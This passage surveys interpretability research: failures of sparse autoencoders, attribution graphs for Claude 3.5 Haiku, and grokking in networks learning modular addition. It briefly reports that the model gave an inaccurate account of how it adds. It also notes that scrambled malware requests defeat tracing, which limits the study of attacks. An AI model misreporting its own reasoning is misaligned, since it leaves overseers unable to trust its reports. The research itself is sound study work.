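Absorption turned up in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. It matters most to someone who wants to use a latent to detect something, such as deceptive behaviour. A list of the texts that activate the latent most strongly would look right because it leaves out the cases the latent misses. The Matryoshka SAE partly remedies this by requiring the first part of the list of latents to reconstruct the activations without the later, more specific ones. According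 to Shi and colleagues, Bussmann and colleagues used this method to cut absorption of first letters from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points.

### Splitting

Splitting is related to absorption but milder. It occurs when one latent in a narrow SAE becomes several more specific latents in a wider one. For example, a latent for mathematics may become one for algebra and one for geometry. In another Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with uppercase "L" and lowercase "l". A classifier given both latents detected "starts with L" much better than a classifier given only one.

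This finer division loses no examples and may even be useful, but it makes the number and meaning of the latents depend on the SAE width the researcher chose. Latents can also be divided by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. When Bussmann and colleagues did this, a latent for Einstein broke into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Neither result shows which level of detail the language model itself uses.

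### Different runs, different latents

If an SAE recovered the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same data from different random weights should find the same ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites two studies of this. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two runs on Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) also found that individual latents often fail to recur, but that the subspaces they span mostly do recur. They also found that the latents that recur carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions.

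The two findings are compatible, because different pairs of directions can span the same plane. The first is a problem for anyone who names individual latents, but removing a whole subspace can rely on the second.

Delisle and Tan found that the latents most important to the model were less likely to recur in another run than latents chosen at random. They measured a latent's importance by how much the model's loss rose when they set the latent to zero, and counted it as shared if another run had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

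Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, extremely large values that early layers produce at a few positions in the text. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Several latents can combine to reconstruct one direction in many ways. Let *v* be PC1 and *e* any direction at right angles to it. Two equally active latents that point along *v* + *e* and *v* − *e* sum to a multiple of *v* because the *e* parts cancel. Another training run can learn a pair with a different *e*, and the TopK loss will be the same. Setting one of the pair to zero leaves the other's *e* uncancelled, which damages the model and makes the latent look important. When Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top latents outside PC1, they got 88 to 100% of the damage on average in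 the four models they checked, as this account predicts.

The same direction distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. If w₁ is the share of the variance along PC1, and the SAE rebuilds that part almost exactly, then

total unexplained share ≈ (1 − w₁) × unexplained share outside PC1

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for all but about 0.11% of the variance. One sparse autoencoder therefore explained 99.96% of the total variance even though it left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

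They correct this by subtracting the PC1 part from the activations, training the SAE on the remainder, and adding the PC1 part back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the proportion of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, excluding latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking worked about as well.

This repairs much of the ranking but not the rest of the instability. Across the whole SAE, only 44 to 68% of latents recurred, with or without the correction. Reconstruction outside PC1 improved by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Using the corrected rankings to pick latents for switching a model between "is" and "are" raised the success rate from zero to only 2% to 38%, depending on the model and the method. These SAEs were also small, with four latents per dimension, and were trained on 5 million tokens, compared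 with the 500 million that Korznikov and colleagues used.

Although the L1 penalty encourages absorption, it helps here. A latent that is only partly aligned with PC1 needs a larger activation to contribute the same amount, so L1 penalizes indirect reconstructions more. Adding it to the TopK loss raised recurrence among the top 50 latents in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Most of those latents were still only partly aligned with PC1, though, so the penalty seems to have made runs converge on the same indirect solution more than it moved them to the direct one.

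### Controls with random directions

Researchers usually judge an SAE on a real model by indirect tests, such as automated interpretability, the kind of description test on which the sparse transformer's neurons did well. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE could do on them if it had hardly learned its directions. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with controls whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

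The control scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing. When a classifier had to detect a concept from a single latent, the control scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. A causal test measured whether editing latents could make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The control scored 0.73 on this test and the trained SAE 0.72.

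The control behind these surprising results is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, was trained as usual. Stricter controls did worse. With the decoder completely frozen, one kind of SAE explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained version at the same sparsity. Scores on the causal test fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

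Even the SAE with a completely frozen decoder scored nearly the same as a trained SAE at detecting concepts from a single latent, perhaps because a few of the tens of thousands of latents will match any concept by chance. The test therefore provides little evidence about learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not as a verdict on SAEs.

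Other tests do separate trained SAEs from controls. Makelov and colleagues used a task in which the model must complete a sentence with "Mary" instead of the repeated "John". They tested whether editing a couple of latents could have the same effect as swapping in activations from a different prompt. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE with its decoder frozen at random values did markedly worse than trained ones.

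Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs on a transformer trained on chess moves, where the true state of the board is known. The best SAEs scored 0.48 for coverage of board properties and 0.85 for reconstructing the board from their latents. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.11 and 0.01, which shows that SAEs can extract something the model learned. But linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98 on both measures, so the SAEs also missed much of the board information in the model.

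### Features that form a curve

An SAE gives each latent a single direction, which poorly suits a feature that needs two or more dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that the days of the week and the months of the year each form a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B. Moving an activation around the ring changes which day or month the model predicts, so the model appears to use this arrangement.

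Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle and only one latent may be active at a time. With 12 latents spaced evenly around the circle, a point halfway between two of them is 15° from the nearest, and the error is sin 15°, or 26% of the radius. Reducing the error to 1% would take about 314 latents. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that if a feature has *d* dimensions and the SAE may use only *k* < *d* latents for it, the number of latents needed grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((d − k)/k) as the permitted error ε shrinks.

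An L1 penalty still rewards splitting latents when more of them are allowed to be active. Reconstructing a point at 45° to two perpendicular latents takes activations that sum to 1.41 times the point's distance from the centre. A new latent pointing straight at the point needs an activation equal to that distance. The penalty therefore favours extra directions even when the existing ones can already reconstruct everything.

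An SAE could learn 12 latents for the months of the year, one for each month. The reconstruction might be excellent, but the separate latents would not show that December is next to January. Something similar seems to happen with counting. A 2026 report found that a model counting characters represents the count as a position on a curve, which the latents break into pieces. Delisle and Tan also cite *Do sparse autoencoders capture concept manifolds?* (2026), by Bhalla and colleagues, among work arguing that some structure in models resists sparse linear decomposition.

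Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the rings. Shi and colleagues note that several correlated one-dimensional features, compressed into one layer, can also form a circle. Moving an activation around the ring changes the output under either interpretation, so this experiment cannot be used to tell which is correct.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If someone already knows which property to look for, an SAE is usually not the best tool. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression on the activations. The study tested four conditions in which SAEs might be expected to help: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets but worse on average in all four conditions. Wu and colleagues compared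 methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model, and found that SAEs were not competitive with prompting, further training, or the difference between the average activations of two sets of examples. In the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, no SAE latent matched a linear probe.

These comparisons measure usefulness and do not settle whether any particular latent corresponds to a feature. They also favour the probe in one respect, because they supply the labelled examples it needs, which exist only for properties someone has already thought of. An SAE can find a property that nobody was looking for, such as the "toxic persona" in models trained on insecure code. Once the property is known, a probe may well detect it better.

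Defenders of SAEs have mostly responded by modifying the method. Dalili and Mahdavi replace the single direction of each latent with a small subspace, so that one group of coordinates can represent a whole ring. In Mistral-7B, one such group contained the months in calendar order. Their version had less absorption than ordinary SAEs, but it reconstructed activations less well in comparisons on GPT-2 with matched budgets. The correction for PC1 is another such modification, and it improves both reconstruction and ranking.

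O'Neill and colleagues at the company Parsed suggest training SAEs on one subject at a time. They used about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and their SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. Some advantage is expected because the Gemma Scope SAEs had to cover every kind of text. An SAE trained on medicine is of little use for finding unexpected behaviour outside medicine.

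### Failures of the method and evidence about superposition

An SAE can fail whether or not a model uses superposition, so these failures are not evidence against it. In the absorption experiment with four features in 50 dimensions, the features were at right angles, with no superposition, yet the SAE still learned the wrong latents. In the synthetic test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, superposition was present by construction, and three of the four kinds of SAE missed most of the features.

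Massive activations are likewise a problem for the training objective and for how researchers rank latents. Curved features are a more serious challenge to the theory, because they conflict with the assumption that each feature is a single direction. But subspaces can overlap as directions can, and Dalili and Mahdavi assume they do. Their results count against one-dimensional features but not against superposition.

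For a similar reason, the successes of SAEs are weaker evidence of superposition than they might seem. An SAE with 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions will return that many directions whatever the model contains. Counting only the latents that recur across runs would be a stricter test. In the SAEs of Delisle and Tan, about half of the live latents recurred, so the recurring ones may outnumber the dimensions. But if a model represents the months as a ring in a plane, they could produce 12 recurring latents from only two dimensions and perhaps only one feature.

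## Attribution graphs and the computation they leave out

A sparse autoencoder lists features that a model may be storing at one layer, but it does not show how the model computed them or what later layers did with them. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) addressed this problem with transcoders, which are wide networks with few active latents, trained to reproduce the output of an MLP sublayer from its input. When these latents replace the MLP's neurons, a researcher can calculate how much one latent contributes to another in a later layer.

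Researchers at Anthropic extended the idea to whole models in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a substitute for the model takes to get from one prompt to one output token.

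### A substitute for the feed-forward layers

Let x^ℓ be the input to the MLP at layer ℓ and y^ℓ its output. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) computes

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

The first line works like the encoder of a JumpReLU SAE and reads the residual stream at layer ℓ. The second line adds up contributions from the latents at layer ℓ and at every earlier layer. A latent that reads the stream at layer 3 can therefore write to the outputs of layers 3, 4, 5 and so on. Training lowers

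Σ_ℓ |y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ|² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c |wᵢ^ℓ| aᵢ^ℓ)

where wᵢ^ℓ contains all the decoder weights of latent *i*, and λ and *c* are constants. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of active latents. A very strong latent costs little more than a fairly strong one.

Letting latents write to many layers shortens the graph, because models often repeat or amplify the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed that path into latents at layer 1.

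The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token. For an 18-layer research model, the figures were 10 million and 88. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the CLT, its top next-token prediction matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. They restricted the test to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens do not inflate the result.

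### An exact match on one prompt

A substitute that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to how the original reached its own. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record what the CLT gets wrong at every layer and token, and add it back as a constant:

y^ℓ = ŷ^ℓ + e^ℓ

Each of these corrections is called an error node. The researchers also freeze the attention weights and the divisors in the model's rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The corrected substitute then reproduces the original model's activations and output scores exactly on that prompt.

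This match is no evidence that the CLT is any good. A CLT that output only zeros would match too, with all of the MLPs' work in the error nodes. The benefit of freezing is that it makes the contributions add up. With its weights fixed, an attention head only copies and scales information, so the one nonlinear step left between latents is each latent's own threshold. The contribution of latent *s* to latent *t* is

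A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of *s*, and w_{s→t} sums over every route from what *s* writes to what *t* reads, whether directly along the stream or through attention heads. The input to *t* before its threshold is the sum of these contributions from all earlier latents, error nodes and prompt tokens.

### Tracing and pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to one. If *M* is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

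B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

*M* covers direct influence, *M*² covers paths of two steps, and so on. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a node that strongly suppressed the answer ranks as highly as one that promoted it just as strongly.

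A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes. The researchers label each latent based on the texts that activate it and combine latents with similar roles into "supernodes". They do this by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. They simplify the published diagrams further, so the diagrams depend on human judgement about which latents belong together and which paths are interesting.

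### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" shows several paths working in parallel. One handles the last digit. Latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a latent that responds to that pair of endings, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths handle rough size, with latents for numbers near 30 and near 59 contributing to latents for a sum of about 92. Together the paths favour 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

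The latent for the pair of endings is an intermediate step that the architecture requires. Before its threshold, the input to a latent that reads two numbers directly is a sum of one term for each, u(x) + v(y), with any constant included in one of them. Rearranging the terms gives

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If the latent fires for 1+4 and for 2+3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must also be positive, so the latent also fires for 1+3 or 2+4. Therefore no latent can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so the model first needs something like a lookup table.

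Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph in the original model by setting groups of latents to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That looks like the right tens digit with the last digit of 9+9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same reasoning would predict 92. The experiments are good evidence for separate paths, but not for an exact account of how the paths combine.

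When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got its answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in schools, but the graph shows a different procedure. Presumably the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training text, and learned addition itself separately. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds, though a partial graph cannot rule out some carrying as well.

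Addition was unusually easy to check because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each latent fired. When they had looked only at examples of ordinary text, they had thought the latent for the pair "6 and 9" detected sums ending in 5. Most subjects have no complete set of cases that would expose such a mistake.

### Three measures of what is missing

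One measure of the omitted computation is the share of variance in the MLP outputs that the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does not reproduce. In the largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained, this normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A second measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that traces back through the graph to the prompt's tokens. The rest traces back to error nodes, where the tracing stops because they have no inputs. Suppose 90% of the output's input comes from one latent and 10% from an error node, while the latent gets 70% of its input from tokens and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the other 37% comes from the two error nodes.

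For a prompt about telephone interviews with a patent examiner, the CLT for the 18-layer model scored 0.61, so error nodes supplied 39% of the influence. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37. A related measure, the completeness score, is the average share of a node's direct inputs that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. On this measure, the CLT and the separate transcoders were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

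The two measures probably differ because of path length. On another example prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If each step keeps 0.80 of the influence with the CLT and 0.78 with separate transcoders, the shares that survive are 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the reported scores. The close agreement is partly luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt. The CLT does better on this score largely because its paths have fewer steps at which to lose influence.

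The third measure is how often a graph helps its readers. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, without a fixed criterion, and even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

None of these figures can be converted into another. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and the four ranked differently on the first two measures.

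| Rule for keeping latents active | Active latents per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK over all layers together | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK over all layers | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 |

JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that score to its larger number of active latents, which gives influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. They excluded tokens with extremely large activations from both training and testing, so massive activations should have had little effect on the variance figures.

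Averages can also hide complete failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The CLT's training data contained little text of this kind. Such failures seriously limit the study of attacks on models, since attackers often use unusual text.

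### Predictable errors and fitted floors

Some of the missing variance has a simple structure. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear map from an SAE's input activations predicted about half of its error and more than 90% of the variation in the error's size.

This shows that the error is not just random noise, but it could arise in several ways. If an SAE's latent activations are all 10% too weak, a linear map can predict the resulting error, and rescaling the latents fixes it. If a feature has no latent, the error is also predictable, because the feature's whole contribution remains in the error along its own direction. Engels and colleagues found signs that the part the linear map could not predict contains fewer features still to be learned, so some of it may come from the SAE's own mistakes. They tested SAEs, and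 the proportions could differ for CLTs.

Another question is whether a larger dictionary of latents would remove the error. Researchers often fit a curve such as

error = c + A m^(−b)

where *m* is the number of latents and *c* is a floor that the error approaches but never reaches. Zhuo and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor, in which the error falls as 1/*m* to the power 0.16. They varied *m* from 8,192 to 32,768 latents per layer. If the curve passes through their result of 27.07% at the largest size, it gives 33.8% at the smallest and 30.2% in the middle.

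A curve with a floor of 10% can match the curve without a floor at both ends of that range and differ from it in the middle by less than 0.1 percentage points. But with about 500 times as many latents, the curve without a floor reaches 10%, while the other is still near 14%. Choosing between them would take very precise measurements or a much wider range of dictionary sizes.

Even a well-supported floor applies only to one kind of dictionary, with a given sparsity and training procedure. It would be evidence that adding latents eventually stops helping, but it would not prove that the remaining activity contains no features or that another method could not find them. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, also reduced the error by about 9% each time they doubled the number of latents allowed to be active.

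### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

Suppose a layer's activations vary along two directions, with variances of 99 and 1, and later layers read only the second. A substitute that reproduces the first direction perfectly and drops the second explains 99% of the variance but omits everything the later layers use. If *e* is a small error in the activations and *g* is the gradient of an output score, the score changes by about *g* · *e*. A small error along *g* can therefore change the answer even when a larger error at right angles to *g* would have little effect.

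In work reported in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors that represent concepts in a model into a part lying in what they call the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vectors' variance, but swapping one concept for another succeeded 59% of the time when they changed that part, compared with 5% when they changed the remainder. If the same holds elsewhere, a substitute could lose most of what matters for a behaviour while missing only a few per cent of the variance, or lose little while missing a large share.

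### Attention and inactive latents

Error nodes represent only the part of the MLP outputs that the CLT fails to reproduce. The graph also omits how the model computes its attention weights. This omission does not lower the replacement score, because the graph freezes attention and takes each weight as given.

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" led back to latents on the letter B in the question. It showed that attention had copied the letter from there, but not why attention had gone to that option instead of the other two, so it left out how the model knew the date. Further work by hand turned up three latents that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that they matter, but the rest of the mechanism is still conjecture.

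In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention layers as well as the MLPs of Leela Chess Zero, a network that treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. They used ordinary transcoders for the MLPs and, for attention, many small heads, only a few of which are active at once. Each small head has its own attention weights and moves a single number between squares, so researchers can see which squares its activation came from. To measure an edge, they subtract a latent and run the rest of the network again, which lets the attention weights change.

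In one position, White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's low probability to latents that gave too much weight to defending a pawn. Three chess players rated how consistently units responded to one thing, on a scale of 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 4.15 for transcoder latents, 3.73 for the attention units and 2.05 for ordinary neurons. This shows that researchers can trace both kinds of sublayer together, but only in a network with a fixed board and clear rules for checking labels, both of which language models lack.

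An attribution graph also leaves out inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In the known-entity circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found, latents for familiar names suppress latents that lead the model to decline to answer. A graph of a confident answer does not show the suppressed latents unless someone already suspects their role and adds them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about a famous person and an invented one.

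### Whether the substitute works like the model

Interventions can test whether the original model works as the graph shows, but some are bound to succeed. If attention stays frozen and the graph has an edge from latent P to latent Q, suppressing P at the right layer must reduce the input to Q by the calculated amount. Researchers therefore need to test whether the effect continues from Q to later latents and to the output, as it did in the addition experiments.

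In broader tests on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on other latents with the influence the graphs implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly good. They also made the same small changes in the model and in the corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged over further layers, especially in size. Interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku often had to be unusually large to affect its answers, which suggests that the latents in the graph carry only part of the mechanism.

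The shorter paths of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may be a source of error. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a toy network whose true circuit they knew. Their CLTs could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this, presumably because the shorter version needs fewer active latents. They also report preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where per-layer transcoders and CLTs sometimes yield very different circuits for the same behaviour.

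This weakens the replacement score as a measure of quality, because removing steps raises the score whether those steps were needless repetition or a real part of the computation. The Copenhagen example may include both. Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other in the separate transcoders, but this was not visible with the CLT. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

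Researchers can now use a public tool, *circuit-tracer*, to compute these graphs and intervene on them in any model that has suitable transcoders. Zhuo and colleagues have released their transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base. Other groups can therefore repeat such comparisons on models larger than toy models. The production-model graphs described here still come from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Interference weights

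An attribution graph covers one prompt. A general account would use connections that are the same for every prompt. The simplest is the virtual weight, the dot product between what one latent writes to the stream and what a later latent reads:

V_{st} = (Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} w_dec^{s→ℓ}) · w_enc^t

The virtual weight between two latents is a sum over the layers between them. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights for a latent that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected latents had no clear relation to games.

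They suspect that many of these connections are interference weights, which exist only because the latents' directions overlap and which the model does not use. Such a weight would do no harm if its two latents never fired in the same context. A CLT with 10 million latents has roughly 50 trillion pairs of latents, so even the largest millionth of the weights would include about 50 million.

To test the idea, they took 1,000 latents from the addition graphs and checked about 150 million tokens for pairs that were ever active together. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected latents that were never active together. This fits the conjecture, but some of these pairs may do so too rarely to appear in the sample. Large negative weights are even harder to judge, since two latents may never be active together because one suppresses the other.

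Their partial remedy multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how active the first latent is when the second is active:

V_{st} × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

With this adjustment, more of the game latent's strongest connections made sense. But the result depends heavily on which latents occur together, so some connections with tiny virtual weights rank near the top. The adjustment also handles inhibition badly, because a latent that reliably silences another is never active at the same time, so their connection gets a score of zero. Restricting the analysis to latents that are active on addition problems worked better, and most of the connections among them were interpretable, but few other subjects are as easy to separate out as addition.

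## Delayed generalisation in networks trained on modular addition

The circuits in the previous sections come from trained networks. To explain why an ability appears suddenly, researchers also need to know what happened inside the network beforehand. They have an unusually complete record of this for very small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1.

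### High accuracy on new sums after a long delay

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the tables of such operations, using a random part of each table for training and the rest for testing. Each number was a separate token, so the network had to learn how the numbers relate to one another from the equations alone.

In one run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely rose above chance until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking.

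The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. When networks learned to combine reorderings of five objects from 25 to 30% of the full table of combinations, removing a further 1% made the median run take 40 to 50% longer to generalise. With much more data, accuracy on the training and test examples rose more or less together. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks never generalised within the steps allowed, even with 95% of the table. Weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero during training, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most of the alternatives.

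### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, for 40,000 passes through the training data (epochs).

The network places the numbers around several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where w = 2πk/P and *P* is the modulus. The network stores the cosine and sine of that angle, and it adds two angles with identities such as

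cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The products come partly from attention, where a head's attention weight and the value it multiplies both vary as waves of the same frequency. The MLP completes the calculation, and the last matrix gives each possible answer *c* a score close to

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

with a separate weight on each frequency, left out here.

If *P* = 7, *a* = 5, *b* = 4 and the frequencies are 1 to 3, the sum *a* + *b* is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. For the correct answer, *c* = 2, *a* + *b* − *c* is 7, so every angle is a whole number of turns, every cosine is 1, and the score is 3. For *c* = 1, the cosines are 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90, which sum to −0.5. Every other wrong answer also scores −0.5, because it gets the same three cosines in some order.

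With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.62, so a little noise could change the result. Using several frequencies widens the gap. Nanda and colleagues' network used only five of the 56 available (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which was enough. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

The evidence for this circuit is strong. With fitted weights, the formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The neurons were much easier to interpret than those of a language model. In 433 of the 512, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance, and replacing all 433 with simple formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

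### Measuring the circuit as it forms

Once they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities computed from a model's internals that track a mechanism as it forms:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves of the five key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone.
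- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those waves are missing. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit for examples it had memorised.

These measures divide the main run into three stages.

| Stage | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
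| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The circuit therefore grew for about 8,000 epochs while the test loss barely moved. During that time the memorised solution was still adding wrong scores on unseen pairs, and the test loss dropped only when weight decay removed that solution.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses a simplified model to show how gradual changes can produce a jump in accuracy. On an unseen pair, the general circuit gives the right answer a score of w_G, and the memorised solution gives some wrong answer a score of w_M. Suppose w_G rises steadily from 4 to 6 while w_M falls from 6 to 4. The network switches to the right answer halfway through. If the scores are similar for all unseen pairs, accuracy on those pairs goes from 0 to 100% at about that point.

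The progress measures explain the jump only in retrospect, because Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network. Four other runs from different random weights settled on different frequencies. Memorisation ended at around 1,400 epochs in all five runs, but the later stages came at different times. Taking the largest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies removes the need to know which ones will matter, but not the need to know the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen.

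### Competition between two circuits

Varma and colleagues offer an explanation of why the general circuit replaces the memorised one. With weight decay, training lowers

L = prediction loss + (α/2)|θ|²

where θ is the list of all the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. The prediction loss keeps falling as the scores of correct answers grow, even when every training answer is already right. Larger scores usually need larger weights, which the second term penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights.

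A memorising circuit has to store more for each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while a general circuit already handles new examples. Above some critical dataset size, the general circuit should therefore be more efficient. Grokking occurs above that size if the general circuit is also slower to learn. In a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorised, the test loss never fell when the general table was less efficient. When both tables were equally quick to learn, generalisation was not delayed.

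Varma and colleagues tested the efficiency claim in real networks that add modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach a given score, but networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit did not.

The theory also predicted a new effect, ungrokking. If a network that has already generalised continues training on a small enough subset of its data, memorisation becomes the more efficient solution and accuracy on the other pairs should collapse. Accuracy did collapse, with a sharp boundary between subset sizes that preserved it and those that destroyed it. The strength of weight decay, α, made almost no difference to the boundary. The theory predicted this too, because α multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally. These results are good evidence for the theory. Neural networks often forget old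 skills when they train on new material, but these networks trained only on data they had already seen.

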